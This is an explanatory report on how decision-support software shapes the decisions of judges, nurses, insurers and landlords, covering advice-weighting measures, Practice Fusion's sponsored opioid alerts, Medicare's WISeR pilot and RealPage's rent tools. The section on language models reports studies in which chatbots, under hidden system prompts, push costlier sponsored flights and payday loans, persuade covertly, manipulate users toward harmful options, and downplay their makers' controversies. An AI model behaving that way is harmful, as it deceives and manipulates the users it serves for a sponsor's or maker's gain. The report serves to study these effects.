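# How decision-support systems influence the people who rely on them

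## What decision-support systems do and how their influence is measured

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, score, draft or recommendation, while the person formally makes the decision. Judges consult these systems when setting bail, doctors when choosing a treatment, insurance staff when deciding how many days of care to pay for, and property managers when setting rents. The organisation that runs the software usually has a goal for it, such as lower costs or faster processing, and judges success by a quantity, such as days of care paid for or revenue growth, which is called its institutional metric. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far this metric shapes decisions formally made by a nurse or a judge, partly because a person whose decision matches the software's advice may have reached the same decision without it.

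### From no software to full automation

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes four decision-making settings, ordered from least to most reliant on an algorithm. In the first, a person decides without software, as when a property manager sets a rent after looking at what nearby flats cost. In the second, the person is given only a prediction, as when an anaesthetist's screen shows a 40% chance that a patient will be sick after surgery. In the third, the person is given a prediction and a recommendation, as when a bail judge receives a risk score and advice to release the defendant without asking for money. In the fourth, a rule determines the outcome, as when a bank's software blocks a card payment and no employee looks at it. The second and third settings are decision support, and the fourth is automation.

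Language models have added more systems to the middle of this range. A model that drafts a letter refusing an insurance claim has in effect recommended refusal, even if a clerk signs the letter. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, note that organisations increasingly take recommendations from such models, often on questions with no right answer to check against.

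A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, such as a 12% chance of rearrest. A recommendation is advice to take a particular action, and no prediction yields one until somebody has decided how bad each kind of mistake would be. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, write this step down for a judge who wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible. The judge should release the defendant whenever the risk of a new crime or a missed court date is no higher than

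cost of a needless detention ÷ (cost of a needless detention + cost of a release that goes wrong)

If a release that goes wrong counts as four times as bad as a needless detention, the cut-off for detention is a risk of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, and a defendant with a 12% risk is released. If it counts as nine times as bad, the cut-off drops to 10% and the same defendant is kept in jail.

Some systems keep scores separate from advice. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for American bail hearings, produces three scores from a defendant's age and criminal history. A separate formula then turns the scores into advice on bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that this formula also includes factors such as the local jurisdiction's resources and tolerance for risk. Judges in two counties could therefore get opposite advice about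 defendants with identical scores. In practice, people can read advice into a score alone. A doctor, for example, may treat a high risk score as a suggestion to order a test even when the system doesn't recommend one.

### Influence as a comparison

A system's influence is the difference between what a person decides with it and what the same person would have decided without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues write D(1) for a judge's decision in a case with the recommendation and D(0) for the judge's decision in the same case without it. Researchers can't observe both, because a judge who has read the recommendation can't go back to deciding without it. They instead compare groups of similar cases, ideally after choosing at random which cases come with a recommendation.

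Ben-Michael and colleagues compared a judge's decisions with and without a system's recommendations in Dane County, Wisconsin. Their results show that the acceptance rate, which is the share of final decisions that match the recommendation for whatever reason, can greatly overstate the system's influence. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of cases where the judge did not. Showing the recommendation therefore raised the match rate by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. This is a net effect, since some decisions may have moved away from the recommendation while others moved towards it.

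Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for the comparison. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments that also found gaps between the trust people reported and what they then did.

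### Why influence is often the purpose

A hospital that buys a decision-support system has wasted its money if no decisions change, so influence is not in itself a fault. In medicine, *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* distinguishes "assistive" rules, which give a clinician a probability, from "directive" rules, whose designers intend them to change what the clinician does.

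*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes two studies of the same model in one Dutch hospital. When anaesthetists saw only each patient's predicted risk of nausea after surgery, they gave more preventive drugs, but no fewer patients felt sick. When the researchers later added a treatment recommendation, prescribing changed more and nausea fell. The recommendation seems to have helped, but it may not account for all of the improvement, because the second study compared periods before and after the change, and most of the doctors in it had already heard the results of the first.

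Whether influence helps depends a good deal on whether the advice is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets from fields including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When the AI was right, people who received its advice were between five and six percentage points more accurate than people who worked alone. When it was wrong, they were less accurate by about the same amount. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so on balance the advice helped. The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as following advice when it helps and refusing it when it does not. Psychologists use the term automation bias for following automated advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

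All of these results depend on having a correct answer to compare decisions against, such as whether a mole is cancerous. There is no such answer for how many days of rehabilitation an insurer ought to pay for, so it is harder to judge whether a shift towards the advice is good or bad.

### Weight of advice

For numerical judgements, psychologists have a standard measure of how far advice moves people. They ask for a first judgement, the estimate a person records before seeing the advice, then show the advice and ask again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first judgement to the advice that the person moves:

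weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

For example, a nurse first estimates that a patient needs 20 days of rehabilitation, the system recommends 14, and the nurse settles on 16. The weight of advice is the nurse's change divided by the gap between the recommendation and the first estimate, which is (16 − 20) ÷ (14 − 20), or about 0.67. It would have been 0 if the nurse had stayed at 20 and 1 if the nurse had adopted 14. A log that records only whether recommendations were accepted or overridden would list this decision as an override, because it departs from the recommendation. The log would not show that the nurse moved two thirds of the way toward the recommendation.

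*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested the advice was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good.

As Love and colleagues explain, a mean of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or from someone who ignores it seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three. The result also depends on the method of averaging. In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, got 0.38 when they averaged the ratio person by person. They got 0.65 when they fitted a single weight to all the same rounds together, because rounds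 where the advice lay far from the first judgement count for more in that method. The ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A nurse who went from 20 to 12 after advice of 14 would score 1.33, and one who went from 20 to 22 would score −0.33. If the advice had been 20, the same as the first judgement, the formula would divide by zero.

For yes-or-no choices, researchers use the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer for the system's. Across the datasets of Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI switched in 34% of cases when it was right and in about 20% when it was wrong. Neither the switch fraction nor the measure for numerical estimates accounts for people who would otherwise have declined to answer, because they have no first answer to compare with their final one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*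 (2026) reports an experiment in which people with no money at stake withheld judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice and about 1% with it.

Weight of advice is also an imperfect measure of influence. The nurse might have come down to 19 days after a second look at the file, without any advice, and the formula would still attribute that one-day reduction to the system. The measure can also understate influence. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of product reviews, found that the summaries swayed readers more when they came first, and often changed nothing when readers had already seen the reviews. Workplace software often shows its advice at the start, so an experiment that makes people commit to a judgement beforehand may understate the advice's influence on an ordinary shift.

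### Two routes of influence

The nurse who moved from 20 days to 16 may have done so for either of two reasons. The nurse may now think this patient will recover sooner, because the system draws on thousands of past patients. Or the nurse may still believe in 20 days but know that any estimate far from 14 requires a written justification and a talk with a supervisor. The weight of advice is 0.67 in both cases, so it does not distinguish a change in what the nurse believes from a response to what the nurse gains or loses by each choice.

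McLaughlin and Spiess add the second route to their model as an extra cost to a judge who releases a defendant against advice to detain and turns out to be wrong. This cost, which might be an audit or a public outcry, is added to the denominator of the fraction that sets the cut-off. With the earlier costs of 1 and 4, the judge releases anyone with a risk of up to 20%. An extra cost of 5 lowers the cut-off to 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. A judge who still puts the risk at 12% after reading the advice now detains a defendant they would have released without the extra cost. Albright found signs of this route among bail judges in Kentucky, who had mostly been using the risk predictions before any recommendation came with them.

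The two routes call for different remedies. When advice influences people by changing what they believe, better information helps. In a hiring experiment in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), people made better choices with recommendations designed to add to what they already knew than with ones simply optimised for the hiring decision. Warnings about the system's known errors are another remedy of this kind. But a warning does little for a nurse who already disagrees with the advice and is worried about how the supervisor will react.

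That nurse's incentives have to change. The organisation could check accepted advice as closely as it checks overrides, so that agreeing is no longer the safe choice. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the software itself. If people are worse off for departing from a cautious recommendation, the system should issue that recommendation less often, and it should give none for the algorithm's least certain predictions. Withholding a recommendation loses some information, but in their model it can still improve decisions, because a judge with no recommendation to go against is free to act on what the defendant said in court.

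### Provider, deployer, user and the person decided about

The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the definitions in the EU's AI Act, distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system under its authority. In the rehabilitation example, a software company is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. The user is the nurse, who reads the advice and makes the decision, and the patient is the person decided about. The Act's definitions mention "affected persons" only in passing, under "AI literacy". Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, finds a similar gap in research on human oversight, which usually examines whether the professional judged well and seldom whether the person decided about could question the terms of the decision.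 Ji points out that the system may already have turned need into a predicted cost by the time a nurse or caseworker sees a file.

These parties can want the same thing. An accurate prediction benefits both the insurer and a patient who is fit to go home after 14 days. Their interests diverge when the prediction is doubtful. The insurer saves money on every day it does not pay for, but the patient is harmed if the stay ends too soon. The provider needs the insurer to renew its contract, so it has a reason to design the system around whatever number the insurer tracks. The nurse wants the right discharge date, but also wants to get through the caseload. Interests can diverge in shopping too. *First Impressions* found that negative AI summaries influenced readers more than positive ones, and suggests that shopping platforms may have an incentive to soften the negative ones.

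A deployer that knows how people respond to advice can use that knowledge to steer their decisions. Liu and Sinchaisri model an adviser that tries to bring the final decision to a target, which may be the truth or an institutional objective. Since people usually move only part of the way toward advice, the adviser does best to overshoot the target. If the insurer's target is 14 days, a nurse who starts at 20 and moves two thirds of the way toward the advice will settle on 16 when advised 14, and on 14 when advised 11. The model assumes that the nurse takes the number at face value. A nurse who suspected it was exaggerated would presumably give it less weight.

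## How an institution's goals get into the advice

The adviser in Liu and Sinchaisri's model exaggerates its numbers, but an insurer that wants shorter stays can influence advice without doing so. Before a nurse sees any advice, someone has chosen what the system predicts, which data stand in for that outcome, how high a risk must be before the system recommends action, when an alert appears and how it is worded. If an outside vendor makes those choices, its contract determines what it earns from them. Any of these choices can shift the advice toward the institution's goal, and some can do so while every prediction stays accurate.

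### The outcome and its stand-in

A rehabilitation system could predict when a patient will manage stairs alone, or it could predict how many days the patient will stay, based on similar patients. Billing records already show the length of past stays, and the insurer pays for those days. nH Predict, a tool that American insurers have used when deciding how long to fund rehabilitation, estimates length of stay. Past stays partly reflect what insurers were willing to cover at the time, so a system trained on them may present an old spending limit as a medical estimate.

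Designers often cannot measure the outcome they care about, so they use a proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known failure of this approach. American health systems wanted to give extra care to the patients with the greatest need, but the commercial algorithm they used to select them predicted what each patient would cost. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where patients were automatically put forward for extra care, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

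The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy at that task would have found little wrong. The disparity could arise without anyone intending it, because cost is easy to measure. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which cut the disparity by 84%. New York regulators challenged UnitedHealth Group over the use of the algorithm, which its subsidiary Optum sold.

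### The cut-off

Suppose the outcome is the right one and the prediction is accurate. The cut-off that turns the risk into advice still depends on whose losses count. Take a system that advises extra care after a hospital stay, and assume for simplicity that the care always prevents a relapse. It should advise the care when

chance of relapse × loss from relapse > cost of care

which puts the cut-off at the cost of care divided by the loss. If a relapse causes a loss of $40,000 and the care costs $3,000, the cut-off is 3,000 ÷ 40,000, or 7.5%. Now suppose the insurer pays for all of the care but bears only half of the loss from a relapse, because the rest falls on the patient as lost wages and pain. Counting only its own money, the insurer would set the cut-off at 3,000 ÷ 20,000, or 15%. A patient with a 10% risk gets extra care under the lower cut-off and none under the higher one, from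 the same prediction.

With 100 such patients, extra care costs $300,000 and prevents ten relapses that would have caused $400,000 in losses, so everyone combined gains $100,000. But the insurer would spend $300,000 to save $200,000.

An insurer could arrive at a cut-off of 15% by leaving out the patient's losses. But a system that counted the whole loss would also arrive at 15% if the care prevented only half of relapses, because the $3,000 would buy half as much protection. To tell a selfish insurer from one that expects only a modest benefit from the treatment, an outsider needs to know the cost, the loss and the assumed benefit as well as the cut-off.

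The pattern of a system's mistakes is another clue to the institution's goals. A cut-off of 15% leaves more patients to relapse without extra care than a cut-off of 7.5%, but gives fewer patients care they did not need. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat organisations that run such systems as agents of the public that may design the systems for private benefit and then keep the design secret. They propose that a strongly lopsided pattern of errors should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could rebut by justifying the pattern. They argue that error rates are a practical starting point because an organisation can publish them without giving away trade secrets or helping people to game the system.

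### Alert rules and the Practice Fusion case

An alert rule determines which patients' records prompt the software to interrupt the doctor. A hospital could set alerts for profitable tests the doctor hasn't ordered but none for unnecessary tests the doctor has ordered. Each alert might be medically sound, yet together they would increase spending. The dispute over the pricing rules in RealPage's rent-setting software shows that software rules can be used to increase revenue outside medicine too.

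The clearest documented case of a sponsor buying an alert involves Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that made electronic health record software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2020 press release, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company asked an opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. In its sales pitch, Practice Fusion told the manufacturer to expect a good return because doctors would prescribe more of the drugs.

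According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* (2020), the software encouraged doctors to record pain scores. If a patient reported pain of four or higher twice within four months, it prompted the doctor to make a care plan and opened a menu of treatments. The menu listed physical therapy, patient education, biofeedback and non-opioid painkillers alongside short-acting and extended-release opioids. A doctor could have taken it for an ordinary list of options. Prosecutors objected that the menu departed from medical guidelines, including those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Crowell & Moring note that the companies had cited research studies in support of the alert, but the government discounted those studies.

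Practice Fusion admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that it had solicited and received kickbacks from the opioid manufacturer in exchange for using its software to influence prescribing. Under such an agreement, prosecutors hold off on a trial while the company meets certain conditions. The government alleged that Practice Fusion had also let drug companies choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for when doctors would see them and, in some cases, draft the wording. It further alleged kickbacks in thirteen other alert arrangements with drug companies. The civil settlement resolved those claims without a finding of liability.

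The $145 million consisted of a criminal fine of $25,398,300, the forfeiture of $959,700 in proceeds and civil payments of $118,642,000. The civil payments also covered claims unrelated to sponsored alerts, including one that the company had obtained government certification for its software by making false statements. Under the agreement, an independent organisation must approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion uses it.

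The case is strong evidence of the sponsor's intent but weaker evidence that the alerts changed what doctors prescribed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" between 2014 and 2019 after receiving alerts that drug companies had helped to design. Some of those doctors would have prescribed the same drugs anyway, and the department does not estimate how many.

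### Wording and instructions to language models

Investigators could read Practice Fusion's alert because it was the same for every doctor. A language model writes new text for each user, and the organisation running it can steer that text through the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message, and the user normally never sees it.

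Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models handle a conflict between the user's interest and a sponsor's. When the system prompt gently favoured sponsoring airlines, most models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81% across models, and the two OpenAI models averaged 53%.

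In another test by Maier and colleagues, the user had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked to book it. The open-weight models still brought up the sponsored flight in about 42% of trials, usually without making the sponsorship clear. The researchers also told models to promote payday lenders and then had a user describe money troubles. The open-weight models promoted the loans in 95.8% of trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. Any mention of a lender counted as promotion, but a hand check of 30 replies suggested this inflated the figure by less than two percentage points.

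Small technical choices can change such results substantially. Maier and colleagues used a second language model to classify the replies. In their first attempt, they gave it too little room to write an answer and measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%, when the original study implied about 65%. They also found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored flight recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI ones. A traveller can easily ask for such a table, but a claims nurse whose software displays a finished draft may have no way to ask and no reason to suspect that asking would help.

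These tests measure what models recommend. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on what people then choose, with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each participant picked a book to keep from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models of the time. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others.

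| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

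The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them, but changed little when sponsored books were moved to the front of its list. People were randomly assigned to versions of the chatbot, so the increase can be attributed to the instruction. With warnings and labels, the share was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive but made the persuasion harder to detect.

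Choosing a free e-book is a low-stakes decision. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, a 2025 randomised trial with 233 participants, tested decisions with more at stake, including financial ones. Each decision had one option that suited the participant best and three that would harm them in different ways. After talking to an AI agent with a hidden objective, participants rated the harmful options higher and the good one lower than before. Giving the agent established manipulation tactics did not increase the harm, so the hidden objective alone seems to have been enough. Neither experiment tested professionals at work. Nurses and judges have more training and accountability than shoppers, so the size of the effect on them could be quite different.

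A model's wording may also serve a company's interests without any instruction from the organisation that deploys the model. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how language models discuss controversies about various AI companies and found that some models downplay those involving their own maker. The bias was too slight to notice in ordinary use and showed up only in statistical tests over many answers. It is unclear whether the companies trained their models to do this or it arose by accident.

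Even the company running the system may not know whether the advice has come to favour its own interests. Online platforms usually judge a change by an A/B test, which shows two versions to different groups of users and compares how many buy. *TourMart* (2026), a study of AI travel agents, points out that a message steering a traveller to a poor match with a higher commission can raise bookings as much as one that finds a better match. The test does not measure whether the traveller benefited. A company that keeps whichever version sells more could therefore steer customers toward poor matches without intending to.

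### Paying the vendor for refusals

In January 2026 Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which pays technology companies according to what they turn down. In six states, six companies use tools such as AI to review requests for 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays it.

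The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, sets out the payment formula in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). For each refused request that qualifies, CMS takes the average Medicare spending linked to that service in the region. It subtracts a discount for the share of such claims that Medicare's contractors were already refusing in 2025, and pays the company 25% of the remainder. Depending on a quality score, CMS then leaves the payment unchanged or cuts it by 5% or 10%.

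If a service usually costs Medicare $2,000 and the discount is 10%, the company would earn 25% of $1,800, or $450, for denying it and nothing for approving it. With the worst quality score, the company would still earn $405 for a denial.

The company loses the whole $450 if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets it approved, or if Medicare pays after an appeal, so an unjustified refusal is profitable only if it stands. If doctors overturned half of a company's unjustified refusals, the company would keep an average of $225 on each, before its own costs. How well the formula protects patients depends heavily on how often doctors have time to challenge refusals.

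CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists further safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits decisions against Medicare's coverage rules. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company pays for each extra review and receives at most one payment per patient for a given service, so it has a reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the programme. The companies must exempt doctors from the reviews if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have 90% of them approved.

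Early results show a troubled start, but they don't establish whether the pay formula has caused wrongful refusals. In Texas, the company approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician had reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. More than half of the requests not approved at first therefore passed on review, which suggests that human review corrected many initial decisions, although those patients had to wait longer.

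The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for CMS's records and published about 1,000 pages of them in September 2026. EFF reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. CMS chose the services because it considers them prone to waste, so a high refusal rate could mean either that the programme is working or that it is refusing necessary care. An independent review of a random sample of refusals would help show which. The records also show one company going against the financial incentive. Before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was.

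*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson's Newsweek report of November 2026, describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of refusals. Two of the companies blamed a rushed start in written replies. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. A report on the programme from Senator Cantwell's office describes a retired postal worker with severe back pain who waited more than seven weeks for an injection that the company first refused and later approved. Delays like this harm patients even when treatment is eventually approved, and the payment formula barely accounts for them.

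Little is public about the software, so nobody outside the programme can say whether the companies' systems recommend refusal at a lower level of doubt than a neutral reviewer would, or how often the clinicians disagree with the recommendations.

### The case for institutional goals

The advice would not be neutral even without the insurer's goals. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to provide more services, and CMS presents WISeR as a check on the unnecessary treatment that results. KFF, a health policy research group, agrees in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* that prior approval can reduce wasteful care. It expects only a modest effect in the first year, partly because rising prices drive much of the spending on the chosen services, and prior approval does not address prices.

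A budget is a legitimate reason to refuse some care, because money spent on an injection that does not help cannot be spent on a treatment that does. Consistency is also a legitimate aim. Two nurses can read the same file and approve different numbers of days, and a shared cut-off keeps a patient's care from depending on which nurse reads the file. Even the insurer's 15% cut-off might be defensible if the public had agreed to limit spending at that point.

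It matters whether the people affected know about the goal and can challenge it. CMS published WISeR's payment formula, and critics have used it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* that the notice launching the programme was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The programme survived, but its opponents could argue about its actual terms. Doctors using Practice Fusion couldn't do the same because they did not know that a drug company's marketing department had helped design the advice on their screens.

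Disclosure seems to work better for institutions than for individuals making a decision. More than half of Salvi and colleagues' participants chose a sponsored book even when the chatbot labelled it as sponsored. A nurse can learn from a label that the insurer has an interest, but not how many days the advice would have recommended without that interest. A regulator that obtained the cost, the loss and the assumed benefit behind a cut-off could work out how much the interest changed the recommendation.

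## How screens, defaults and extra work push users to accept

A recommendation designed to raise revenue achieves nothing if users ignore it. The screen and the office routine around it can discourage them from doing so by making the recommendation quick to accept and slow to refuse. RealPage, a Texas company, sells rent-setting software to landlords and by its own estimate has at least 80% of the American market. In August 2024 the federal government and several states sued it under antitrust law, mainly alleging that competing landlords supplied private rent data to the same software, which then kept their prices aligned.

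The amended complaint, printed in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), also describes how two RealPage products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, led property managers to follow their recommendations. RealPage denies these allegations and settled with the federal government before trial. The complaint quotes RealPage's training materials and staff at length, which makes it more informative than a bare accusation, but the government chose the quotations.

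### One morning in a property manager's office

The software groups a building's flats into floor plans, such as one-bedroom flats of similar size, and recommends a new rent for each floor plan every night. The property manager has until 9:30 a.m. to review the recommendations and can accept each one, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different figure.

A manager can accept all the recommendations at once but must refuse them one at a time, with a "specific business commentary" for each. Keeping yesterday's rent counts as a refusal, so it also requires a written reason. RealPage told managers that the reason should be something the model could not account for, such as construction nearby. That seems to rule out the most basic objection, that the model has misjudged demand, because the model does try to account for demand.

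The reasons go to a pricing advisor, who usually works for RealPage. Within an hour, the advisor puts the agreed rents into effect and sends any disputes to the landlord's regional manager, who is typically the property manager's boss. If the property manager wants to cut a rent that the model wants to raise, the advisor stops the process and contacts the property manager's superiors. One client complained to RealPage that the design made it hard to do anything but accept.

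A manager who receives recommended rents for a building's twelve floor plans might prefer a different rent for five of them. Accepting all twelve takes a few seconds. If each refusal requires a written reason that takes five minutes, refusing five takes 25 minutes and may lead to a call from the boss. The manager will probably still object to a rent that looks badly wrong, but may accept one that is off by $20. If all five differences are small, the log could contain twelve acceptances even though the manager disagreed with five of the recommendations.

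Nervous managers may cut rents too quickly when flats are empty, and having to write down a reason encourages them to reconsider. One client told RealPage that escalation stopped managers from acting on emotion. But the routine did nothing to slow down managers who accepted a bad recommendation without thinking.

### Auto-accept

Both products can also apply recommended rents without anyone's approval. By default, this auto-accept function allows changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, but the landlord can change these limits or switch the function off.

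Landlords can also turn on partial acceptance, which applies as much of a recommended change as the limit allows. If the system recommends a 5% rise and the daily limit is 4%, the rent goes up by 4%. With partial acceptance and the default limits, a run of large recommended increases could raise a $2,000 rent to $2,060 on the first day, about $2,122 on the second and the weekly maximum of $2,160 on the third. Nobody needs to look at those prices, so within its limits auto-accept is automation rather than decision support.

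RealPage's internal guidance instructed staff to make sure auto-accept was on when they set up a new client. According to the Department of Justice, the company's training material described the long-term aim as building enough trust that clients would let auto-accept run with limits so wide that it would, in effect, accept everything.

RealPage trained its advisors to suggest that landlords who did not want auto-accept switch it on with limits of 0%. At that setting the function never accepts a price change, so rents are the same as if it were off. But the landlord has now agreed to use auto-accept, so in later conversations the advisor only has to argue for a wider limit.

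### Recommendations that rise more easily than they fall

Managers have to justify rejecting a recommended rent whether they want to charge more or less. According to the government, this extra work still pushed rents mostly upward because several of the software's rules kept its recommendations high.

The software estimated the range of rents that competing buildings charged for similar flats. It could recommend a rent above that range but never one below it. Under a rule called the governor, the software recommended the model's best price for today if that price would bring in more revenue than the previous day's. If it would bring in less, because demand had weakened, the software recommended the recent average rent instead.

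Another rule, revenue protection, applied when the model predicted too little demand to reach the building's target occupancy. The software then lowered the target number of leases, which reduced the need to cut the rent. In June 2023 a landlord with many flats to fill told RealPage that something in the model must be broken, because it was not cutting rents by much. RealPage explained that the model predicted more revenue from leasing fewer flats at higher prices.

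Combined with the extra work of refusing a recommendation, these rules can make the higher rent the easier choice whether the model's best price is above or below the current rent. For example, suppose a floor plan rents for $2,000. If the model's best price is $2,040, the software recommends $2,040, and a manager who would rather leave the rent alone has to write a reason. If the best price is $1,960, the governor recommends the recent average of, say, $2,000, and a manager who would rather cut the rent has to write a reason.

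### Revenue growth instead of occupancy

Clients who used RealPage's pricing advisors agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy, the share of flats with a tenant. They also agreed to change leasing agents' commissions to encourage sales behaviour that supported revenue growth.

Whether a recommendation looks successful can depend on the measure used. If a landlord with 100 flats lets 96 of them at $2,000 a month, the building brings in $192,000 a month. If the landlord raises the rent to $2,100 and lets only 93, it brings in $195,300, which is 1.7% more, but three more flats stand empty. A leasing agent who earns a flat fee per lease loses three fees and so has a reason to argue for a lower rent, unlike an agent whose commission depends on the building's revenue.

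A landlord is entitled to prefer revenue to a full building, and agents who earn a fee per lease may push for rents that are too low. But renters pay for the change, and the landlord watches occupancy less closely, even though it could show that the recommended rents are too high.

### Why the acceptance rate misleads

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent is within 1% of it. By that definition, landlords accepted between 40% and 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023, which seems to mean that they rejected at least half.

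RealPage counts its software's rent recommendation as accepted only if the final rent is within 1% of it. For a $2,000 recommendation, that means a rent between $1,980 and $2,020. A manager who moved from $1,900 to $1,970 after seeing the recommendation would count as having refused it. The software looks far more influential when the range is wider. According to the Department of Justice, nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%. A RealPage employee said the gap between the recommended and final rents was a more useful measure than a count of acceptances.

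The acceptance rate also does not reflect effects that build up over time. If the software recommends a 2% rise every day for ten days, and the manager accepts five times and keeps the old rent five times, the acceptance rate is 50% but the rent has gone up by about 10%. The software also influences prices when the manager overrides every recommendation. Once the manager has set the rent for a floor plan, the software works out a price for each flat and length of lease, and it sets higher prices for leases that would end when many others do.

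A final rent close to the recommendation does not prove that the software influenced the manager. Rents seldom change much overnight. If yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,060, a manager who rejects the recommendation and keeps the old rent is still within 3% of it. When the recommended change is smaller than about 1%, keeping yesterday's rent counts as acceptance under RealPage's definition. Managers who know their neighbourhood might also have chosen similar rents without the software. The rent a manager chose before seeing the recommendation would be a better starting point for measuring influence.

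Stories of rising rents have the same weakness. One landlord told RealPage that it had raised rents by more than 25% within eleven months of adopting YieldStar. Without a comparison to similar buildings that did not adopt it, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the software rather than the market.

Reported acceptance rates for RealPage's suggested rents vary widely. RealPage put the figure for new leases below 50% in a statement reported by Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, while the attorney general of Washington, D.C., alleged that landlords followed the suggestions more than 90% of the time. *RealPage Saga Continues*, by the law firm Taft, describes private claims of 80–90%. Different definitions could explain much of the gap, since the rate in the government's figures roughly doubles when acceptance includes rents within 5% of the suggestion instead of 1%.

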